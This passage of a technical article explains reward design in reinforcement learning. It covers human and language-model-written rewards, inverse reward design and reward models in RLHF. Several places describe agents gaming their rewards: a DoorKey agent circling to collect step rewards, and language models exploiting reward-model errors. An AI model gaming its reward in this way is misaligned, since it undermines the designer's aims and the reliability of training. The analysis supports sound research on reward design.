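They tried an average of 4.1 different rewards, whereas Singh and colleagues had tried 3,240. All but 3 per cent of them added rewards or penalties beyond the fitness function, although every available algorithm could learn from fitness alone.

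To check the final rewards, Booth and colleagues computed a nearly perfect policy for each one and compared its fitness with the best possible. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. So 16 participants, or 53 per cent, had written a reward that would mislead a perfect agent in some environments.

One participant's reward was −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for having only one of the two needs, and 1 for having neither. An agent that stays at the water collects about 0.5 per step. If it walks to the food and arrives before it gets thirsty, it can eat about ten times, for an extra 0.5 each time, or 5 in total. It then walks back thirsty and loses 0.55 per step compared with staying at the water. The agent loses 1.65 over the 3-step walk in the easiest environments and 4.95 over the 9-step walk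 in the hardest, where it also gets thirsty before reaching the food about six times in ten. A perfect agent would therefore go to the food in the easy environments but stay at the water in the hard ones.

The participants' comments suggest why they made such mistakes. Most (83 per cent) talked about setting each number according to how good that situation was, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant reasoned that thirst was worse than hunger and gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, which would lead a perfect agent to drink forever.

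A reward that fails this check wasn't necessarily a bad choice, because the participants' agents were imperfect. Sorg's best reward for lives of 12,000 to 25,000 steps punished the agent for eating fish, and it would have failed too. But Sorg had measured the fitness his reward produced in that particular agent during his search, while the participants mostly seem to have believed that their rewards described the task.

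### The same reward with a different learner

Booth and colleagues also tested how well rewards carry over from one learner to another. They gave 5,196 rewards to Q-learning agents, varied the discount factor or the learning rate, and ranked the rewards by fitness under each setting. They then compared four algorithms on 107 rewards the participants had written. DDQN is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, while PPO and A2C adjust a policy directly. The table gives the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

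| Learners compared | Number of rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Q-learning, discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Q-learning, discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Q-learning, learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
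| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

How well a reward worked for one learner barely predicted how well it would work for another. Some of this disagreement may be noise, since each score averages only ten agents and many rewards may be about equally good. Ranking the same rewards twice with the same learner would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

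But noise doesn't explain the largest differences. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 further runs, Q-learning agents with this reward averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.8, but about 13,000 when it was 0.99. The discount factor probably matters so much because an endless run of −1 is worth −5 at 0.8 and −100 at 0.99. If the learner's values start near zero, its optimistic exploration therefore lasts much longer at 0.99.

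Another reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. When the researchers repeated the comparison 30 times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still large, though smaller, as one would expect after picking an extreme case out of many.

The formal statement implies that changing the learner can change the best reward. Replacing agent A with agent B leaves the fitness function and the environment distribution unchanged, but it changes which histories each reward leads to. The optimal reward for A may therefore be a poor one for B, and can even give B less fitness than the fitness-based reward would. Among the 107 rewards, the fitness-based one was the best for both PPO and A2C.

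Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit if it does better than some other reward with the learners the designer used but worse over a wider range of learners. A designer who doesn't know which learner will use the reward could instead maximise expected fitness averaged over the likely ones. This is a third problem, and the reward that solves it may not be the best for any single learner.

In a related test, the researchers trained standard versions of PPO, A2C and DDQN with every reward that 22 participants had tried. They counted a participant as overfitting if, with any of the three algorithms, a discarded reward beat the final one by at least 20,000 steps without hunger. Fifteen of the 22 participants (68 per cent) had overfit their rewards. One had discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN in favour of one that scored 1,031.

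This test is easy to fail, however. If the three algorithms' rankings are unrelated, a reward picked at random from four has a 1 in 64 chance of being the best for all three. The 20,000-step margin allows for small losses, but the 68 per cent is still better evidence that rewards carry over badly between algorithms than that the participants had tuned theirs too closely to one algorithm.

### A written reward as evidence

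In the work of Singh and colleagues, the agent is limited and the designer searches well. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, consider a designer who is limited too and may write down the wrong reward. They define a reward design problem, which they credit to Singh and colleagues, as four things:

$$P = \langle r^{*},\ \tilde M,\ \tilde{\mathcal R},\ \pi(\cdot\mid\tilde r,\tilde M)\rangle$$

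Here r* is the true reward, which serves as the fitness function. M̃ is the environment the designer has in mind, R̃ is the set of proxy rewards r̃ the designer can choose from, and π is a model of how the agent will behave in M̃ if it receives r̃. The designer picks an r̃ that should lead to behaviour with a high true reward.

The designer in this model usually picks a good proxy but can make mistakes. Each history ξ has a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps on grass, and a reward is a list of weights on those features. If the true weights are w*, the probability that the designer writes the weights w̃ is

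$$P(\tilde w\mid w^{*},\tilde M)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\ \big|\ \xi\sim\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

The expectation is the fitness of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. At β = 0, every reward is equally likely. At β = 1, a reward that produces 2 more units of fitness than another is e² (about 7.4) times as likely. When β is large, the designer almost always picks an optimal reward.

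An agent that has received w̃ can use Bayes' rule to work backwards to the true weights:

$$P(w^{*}=w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\ \propto\ \frac{\exp(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

P(w) is the agent's prior belief, and φ̃ is the average feature list of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃. Z̃(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written.

### Lavaland

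Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world called Lavaland. A designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. She tests her reward on maps that are 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. These maps contain no lava, so she doesn't think to penalise it. The robot is then used on maps with 5 per cent lava, and if it takes her reward literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

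A robot can instead treat the reward as evidence. Whatever reward Alice had written, the robot would have spent no time on lava in the training maps, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero. The weight on lava is therefore multiplied by zero in both exp(βwᵀφ̃) and Z̃(w), so it affects neither. If the robot's prior treats the weights as independent, Alice's reward makes its belief about grass more precise but doesn't change its belief about lava.

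Being uncertain doesn't make the robot avoid lava by itself. If it thinks lava is as likely to be good as bad, the average weight is zero, and a robot that maximises expected reward still drives through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make it plan cautiously. It draws a sample of possible weights from its beliefs, values each square by the worst of them, and chooses the route with the highest total:

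$$\xi^{*} = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \sum_{s_t\in\xi}\ \min_{w}\ w^{\top}\phi(s_t)$$

For example, if the sampled weights for lava range from −1 to 1 and those for dirt are all close to 0.1, a lava square counts as −1 and the robot drives around it.

In a second version, the robot has two sensors that always agree during training. On the new maps, one sensor reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target. Alice's reward may rely on the second sensor, but a reward that relied on the first would have worked equally well in training. The cautious robot therefore heads for a target that both sensors detect.

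In both versions, the robots that treated the reward as evidence entered lava less often than those that took it literally. The method also worked when lava had no feature of its own. In that test, the robot saw only 50 numbers per square, and Alice had fitted the reward to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target. The method worked less well when Alice first trained a classifier to label each square. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, and both kinds of robot entered lava more often.

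A cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and suggest that the robot ask the designer about anything unfamiliar.

The inference also depends on having the right model of the agent. In these experiments, it assumes that Alice expects the robot to behave almost optimally. Given Sorg's reward for a life of 20,000 steps, which punishes eating fish, the same method would predict an agent that avoids fish and infer that the designer doesn't want any. With an accurate model of Sorg's slow Q-learner, it would predict an agent that lives on worms, which is about the best that agent can do in the time. That behavior is consistent with a designer who values a fish as much as 25 worms.

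Designers' mistakes can also make the inference wrong. The formula assumes that a skilled designer rarely writes a reward that leads to very bad behaviour in the training environment. Yet one of Booth's participants wrote a reward that would make a perfect agent drink forever, which the inference would treat as evidence that the participant wanted this behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out systematic errors of this kind. Booth and colleagues suggest building them into the inference, because many of their participants ranked situations without adding up the rewards.

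### When the fitness function is wrong

Alice knew what she wanted but tested her reward on maps without lava. A more thorough search wouldn't have helped, because rewards that differ only in their weight on lava have the same fitness on those maps.

If the fitness function itself is wrong, the size of its error limits how much harm a better search can do. Let J_F(r) be the expected fitness with reward r, J_U(r) the value of the agent's behaviour by what the designer really wants, and e(r) the error, so that J_F(r) = J_U(r) + e(r). Suppose r̂ has the highest measured fitness and r_U is the reward the designer would really prefer. Since J_F(r̂) is at least J_F(r_U),

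$$J_U(r_U) - J_U(\hat r)\ \le\ e(\hat r) - e(r_U)$$

The designer's loss can be as large as the difference between the two errors. A wider search finds rewards with higher measured fitness, and some of them will score well because of the error. A small error on ordinary behaviour doesn't help much, because the search may settle on unusual behaviour. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves a related result for rewards learned from data. Such a reward can be accurate on its data and still produce a policy far worse than the best one, mainly because training takes the policy into situations that are rare in the data.

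Separating the two functions makes these errors easier to locate, though it doesn't prevent them. Booth and colleagues advise designers to define the reward twice, once to specify the problem and once as a setting that helps the algorithm learn. The agent that drinks forever collects 0.3 on most steps, so it looks successful by its own reward. But it is hungry on almost every step, so its score on a separate fitness function is low, which shows that the agent reward is at fault. If an agent has high fitness but the designer dislikes what it does, the fitness function is wrong. If its fitness is high in training and low afterwards, the designer should suspect the training environments. In Lavaland, the designer can make this last comparison only after the robot has driven into the lava.

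### Helping people choose

More recent studies suggest that people still find it hard to judge a reward by reading it. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 practitioners to choose the better reward from pairs of rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, many of them taken from Booth's study. The researchers scored each reward by its average results with three table-based learners at many settings. Unaided, the participants picked the better reward 65 per cent of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance.

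The participants chose correctly 93 per cent of the time when they also saw an alignment score, which measures how closely a reward agrees with an expert's ranking of histories. If the reward and the ranking agree on five out of six pairs of histories, the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. In this study, the "expert" ranking came from the fitness function.

The score measures whether a reward expresses the designer's aim, not whether it suits the learner. For example, potential-based shaping doesn't change the score, although it can greatly change how fast a Q-learner learns. Sorg's penalty for fish would lower the score, even though the penalty was part of the best reward for his agent.

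The alignment score also seems to help people write rewards from scratch. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained with the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts if the designer had seen the score, and in 20 per cent if not (p = 0.042). With so few participants, both figures are very uncertain. Even with the score, people adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. According to the paper, most practitioners still use trial and error.

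### Rewards written by language models

A language model can write a reward as a short program and revise it after seeing how training went. A 2025 survey, *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, describes three such systems whose rewards match or surpass those of human experts. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found much less consistent results in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for grid puzzles and trained PPO agents with them. The table gives success rates at the end of training for four of the nine puzzles.

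| Puzzle | Task reward only | Model's first attempt | After up to three revisions | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On the last two puzzles, the agents did best with the task reward alone. One of the model's failures on DoorKey closely resembles the experts' mistake in Hungry-Thirsty. The model gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles to collect it, solving the puzzle only about 5 per cent of the time.

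Wang and colleagues' system detects such failures by comparing the agent's reward with its success rate. If the reward is high and success is rare, the system warns the language model that the agent may be exploiting the reward. This check applies Booth's advice, and it depends on a correct fitness function. Two simulated running and hopping tasks had no measure of success, so the system recorded a success rate of zero and issued the warning after every trial. In response, the language model removed useful parts of the reward.

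Much of the benefit of revision may come from better instructions. The prompts for the revised rewards in the table listed common mistakes, while the prompts for the first attempts did not. When Wang and colleagues included the same advice and a full description of the puzzle in both sets of prompts, Haiku's first attempts on DoorKey rose to 79.2 per cent. With Claude Opus 5, first attempts reached 91.1 per cent on DoorKey and 84.2 per cent on KeyCorridor, and revision raised both to 99.9 per cent. Across three language models and two puzzles, revision raised the average in five of six cases, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

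Sometimes the designer has no fitness function to check a reward against. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the designer can describe good racing but can't score it. One model writes the rewards, a second compares videos of the trained agents to pick the best, and a person can add comments. The system produced drivers competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level program with a reward that experts had refined over a long time. But because the second model's choices replace the fitness function, the search will also favour any behaviour that model wrongly picks as better. The search also compares agents after 300 rounds of training, while the final agent trains for 1,500, and the fish-and-worm world shows that the best reward for a short life can be poor for a long one.

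Booth's study compared learners, but Wang's and Ma's studies each used a single algorithm. Wang and colleagues trained every agent with PPO and make no claim about other algorithms. A language model can quickly write a new reward for a new learner, but the designer still has to train that learner to find out whether the reward suits it.

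## Reward models as teachers of language models

A designer who trains a large language model often takes the reward from a second neural network, called a reward model. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give a higher score to the answer they prefer. The designer then trains the language model by policy gradient on its own answers to many prompts, so that answers with above-average scores become more likely. Most versions also add a penalty for moving away from the initial model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model's probabilities and the initial model's. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

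Before this training begins, designers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, which is the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that a language model can learn very slowly from an accurate reward model, and that the best reward model depends on which language model is learning. Their set-up contains the parts of the optimal reward problem:

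| Part of the problem | In RLHF |
|---|---|
| Agent | The initial language model, with its training rule and settings |
| Environments | The prompts |
| Lifetime | The training budget |
| Agent reward | The reward model's score |
| Fitness | The true reward that the language model reaches |

The true reward here is a score that captures what people want. A reward model that always equalled this score would be the fitness-based reward.

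### Why a correct ranking can teach slowly

The theory depends on the variance of the reward. For one prompt, this is the average squared difference between an answer's score and V, the average score of all the answers the language model might give. The variance is high if the answers the model is likely to give have clearly different scores. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure the gaps between them.

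The simplest softmax policy has one adjustable number θ_y, called a logit, for each answer y, and gives each answer a probability π(y) proportional to e^θ_y. Without a KL penalty, policy gradient changes the logits at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - V\big]$$

If all the likely answers have almost the same score, the bracketed term is close to zero for each of them. A rare answer may have a much higher score, but its small probability makes the product small too. Neither kind of answer changes the policy much.

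The main theorem covers language models that write an answer one token at a time. Let t_γ be the training time needed to raise the expected true reward by γ. Then

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; C\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

Here π₀ is the initial model, and the expectation averages over the training prompts. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer, however accurately the reward model ranks answers. The proof shows that low variance makes both the gradient and its rate of change small, so training cannot quickly recover from a slow start. C depends on the maximum length of an answer, γ, the KL penalty and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. Razin and colleagues concede that this response could in theory grow enough during training to offset low variance.

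A second theorem compares two reward models for a policy with one logit per answer. One ranks every pair correctly but gives answers such similar scores that learning takes arbitrarily long. The other ranks one good answer first but gets nearly every other pair wrong, yet the language model learns quickly because that one answer scores far above the rest. Good and bad teachers exist at almost every level of accuracy, so the theorem doesn't imply that accuracy is harmful.

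The result also depends on how the designer uses the scores. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers and the designer keeps the one with the highest score, without training the model further. A perfectly accurate reward model is then always optimal, because only the order of the scores matters.

### Three answers

Suppose there is one prompt with three possible answers, and two reward models that score them as follows:

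| Answer | Initial probability | True reward | Ordered model | Swapped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Best | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The ordered model ranks all three pairs correctly, while the swapped model reverses the top two. But the ordered model gives almost the same score to the two answers that make up 99 per cent of the language model's output. The variance of its scores is 0.0099, compared with 0.0883 for the swapped model, about nine times as high.

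With F(y) as the true reward of an answer and F̄ as its current average, the true reward rises at the rate

$$\frac{d\bar F}{dt} = \sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big[r(y)-V\big]\,\big[F(y)-\bar F\big]$$

At the start, this is 0.0008 for the ordered model and 0.0119 for the swapped model, so the swapped model raises true reward about 15 times faster. Following the gradient in very small steps gives these values for the expected true reward:

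| Training time | Ordered model | Swapped model | True reward used directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 40 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 80 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The swapped model settles at 0.8, because it teaches the language model to give the good answer every time. The ordered model overtakes it at a training time of about 63 and eventually reaches 1. A designer with a budget of 40 should therefore choose the swapped model, and one with a budget of 80 should choose the ordered model. The best reward depends on the length of training, as it did on the length of life in the fish-and-worm world.

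The fitness-based reward is not the better choice at either budget. It draws the language model toward the good answer, and once the model gives that answer nearly every time, it takes well over a thousand units of time to switch to the best one.

The variance bound is far from exact here. For a policy of this kind, Razin and colleagues prove a version that uses the square root of the variance. Under that version, gaining 0.5 in true reward takes at least 4.4 units of time with the ordered model and 1.5 with the swapped one, but the actual times are about 60 and 9. Low variance therefore guarantees slow learning, but learning can also be slow when the variance is high.

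### Experiments with six reward models

To test the theory, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset. They used 33,135 samples to train reward models and 8,284 for the policy-gradient stage. They used a published reward model, ArmoRM, in place of the true reward because asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much.

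The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of data. The share of prompts that came with pairs of answers written by the initial language model varied from 0 to 100 per cent, and the rest came with the dataset's own answers. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM itself, with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This keeps the ranking perfect but removes nearly all the signal on those prompts. They put all the rewards on a common scale, since doubling every score would otherwise quadruple the variance without separating the answers any better.

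| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the language model's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model with a perfect ranking but low variance raised true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. That model was designed to fail, but even training on the unaltered true reward raised true reward more slowly than training on a learned reward model in the first couple of epochs. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner than those from the true reward, and true reward sometimes fell as the language model exploited the learned models' errors.

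The researchers repeated the experiment with the smaller Pythia-1B, with different initial fine-tuning, and with another reward model as the true reward. The table shows the correlation, across the six reward models, between each measure and the gain in true reward after one epoch.

| Experiment | Variance | Accuracy | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.40 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
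| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.26 | −0.24 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, another true reward | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.73 |

Variance alone was a strong predictor only in the main experiment. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The researchers acknowledge that the artificial reward model also lowers the correlations for accuracy. Variance predicted the rise in the reward used for training much better, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.98. This fits the theory, because variance determines how far the policy can move and accuracy affects whether it moves in a useful direction.

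### Different language models, different teachers

The theory also implies that no reward model is best for every language model. Suppose a prompt has two excellent answers, and each of two reward models gives 1 to a different one of them and −1 to everything else. A language model that sometimes gives the first answer and almost never the second will learn quickly from the reward model that gives 1 to the first. It will learn slowly from the other reward model, which scores nearly all its answers at −1, so the reward variance is close to zero. That second reward model is the better teacher for a language model that sometimes gives the second answer and almost never the first, even if both language models start with the same expected true reward.

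Razin and colleagues tested this with four published reward models and six initial language models. The table's first row gives each reward model's score on RewardBench, a benchmark that ranks reward models by accuracy. The other rows give the gains in true reward, averaged over three runs.

| Initial language model | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
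| (RewardBench score) | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The standard deviations are mostly between 0.003 and 0.014, so some of these differences, including all those in the last row, mean little. But GRM-Gemma-2-2B was clearly better than GRM-Llama-3.2-3B for Pythia-1B and clearly worse for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was the best teacher for Llama-3.2-1B despite its much lower benchmark score.

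RM-Gemma-2B's rewards had the highest variance for all six language models, and those rewards rose the most in training. But RM-Gemma-2B never produced the largest gain in true reward, because it was also the least accurate on the language models' answers.

The training algorithm also affects how the reward models compare. The main runs used RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares answers to the same prompt with one another. When the researchers switched to GRPO, a related method, RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its lead as a teacher of Llama-3.2-1B, and the four reward models ended within 0.016 of each other.

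### Where the fit is loose

Razin and colleagues compare reward models but don't search for an optimal one. In the three-answer example, neither reward model is optimal if scores can range from −1 to 1. Scoring the best answer at 1 and the other two at −1 would lead the policy along almost the same path as the ordered model, in half the time.

The prompts also don't quite match the environments in the 2010 equation. The agent starts afresh in each of those environments, whereas one language model trains on all the prompts together, and what it learns from one can change its answers to another. Sorg's version with a single environment fits better. Fitness also depends only on the language model at the end of the budget, so poor answers before then don't directly lower it.

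Finally, the experiments use another reward model, ArmoRM, to measure true reward. A reward could therefore look like a good teacher because it shares ArmoRM's mistakes. This is the familiar problem of an error in the fitness function. Repeating the experiment with a different model in ArmoRM's place reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

### Errors that help

The swapped model's mistake speeds up early learning, and the ordered model's low score for the good answer prevents a long delay later. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), from the same Princeton group, explain the second effect in a follow-up paper, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They prove that if the best answer is rare enough at the start, training on the true reward can stall near a mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time. Giving the mediocre answer a low score prevents this stall, much as Sorg's penalty for eating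 worms kept his agent from settling for them.

By the same reasoning, a middling score for a bad answer can slow learning even when the best answer still has the highest score. An error hardly matters if the wrong score is below the language model's current average score, because training usually makes that answer less likely anyway. Errors on very rare answers also hardly matter, because they have little influence on the updates.

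Shang and colleagues used this to build a measure of accuracy that ignores ranking mistakes unlikely to do harm. They trained four language models of up to about 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so a designer still can't reliably pick a reward model without first training a language model with it.

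They also tested partial credit. Each prompt asked Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint the response met, and the other gave 1 only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier than the other, the model could learn only the easy one with partial credit, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked. In some exceptions, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the difference in difficulty alone doesn't determine which reward works better.

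Other researchers have tried to raise the variance directly. Multiplying every score by a constant does this, but it also amplifies the noise in the gradient estimates, and in preliminary tests it didn't change the pattern that Razin and colleagues found. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) instead proposes an algorithm that adjusts a given reward model's scores to increase their variance, and builds it into GRPO.

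### Choosing a reward by the result of training

If no measure taken before training is reliable, a designer can train with several rewards and keep the one that gives the best result. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) does this for rewards that spread credit over the parts of an answer. An outer search proposes weights for the reward, an inner run trains a language model with them, and the trained model's average reward on validation prompts guides the next proposal. This is very close to the optimal reward problem, although the validation reward is again a stand-in for what people want.

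Bilevel RLHF has the same two levels but often a different outer goal. In *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the inner level trains a language model to write positive tweets, and the outer level adjusts the reward model to match human preferences. Standard RLHF trains the reward model on text from the initial language model and then freezes it. The bilevel method keeps updating the reward model as the language model changes, and the paper reports a substantial advantage over standard RLHF. Because the outer level optimizes agreement with people's comparisons, it does not directly select for rewards that teach faster.

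Many bilevel methods also assume that the inner level finds the exact optimum. For a reward r, a KL penalty of strength β and an initial model π_ref, that optimum is

$$\pi_r^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_r(x)}$$

where Z_r(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) uses this formula to turn a bilevel problem into a single search over policies, with no separate reward. The simplification leaves out the training budget, which is what made the swapped model useful.

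Even a language model that reached this optimum could benefit from a reward other than the true one. In the three-answer example with β = 0.1, training on the true reward would give an expected true reward of 0.89, because the KL penalty favours the good answer over the rarer best one. Training on the ordered model would give more than 0.99. The ordered model helps because the language model maximises reward minus the penalty, while the designer here counts only the true reward. If the designer also wanted the language model to stay close to its initial version, the penalty would belong in the fitness function, and the ordered model's advantage would disappear.

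In some two-level methods, the inner learner is the reward model itself, and no language model is trained to test the reward. *FunPRM* (2026), for example, corrects noisy scores for partly written computer programs. It updates a reward model for one step on the corrected scores, checks how well that model predicts the scores of finished programs, and adjusts the corrections accordingly.

*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) describes an outer search over shaping rewards with RLHF as the inner loop. But the published algorithm fits the shaping reward to preference pairs and runs RLHF only afterwards. Chu reports a win rate of 90.8 per cent on a standard instruction-following test, compared with 86.9 per cent for the best alternative tested.

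Chu also claims that the shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged because it is based on a potential. But every answer ends, so the term for the final state remains and can change which answer is best unless the potential is the same for every finished answer.
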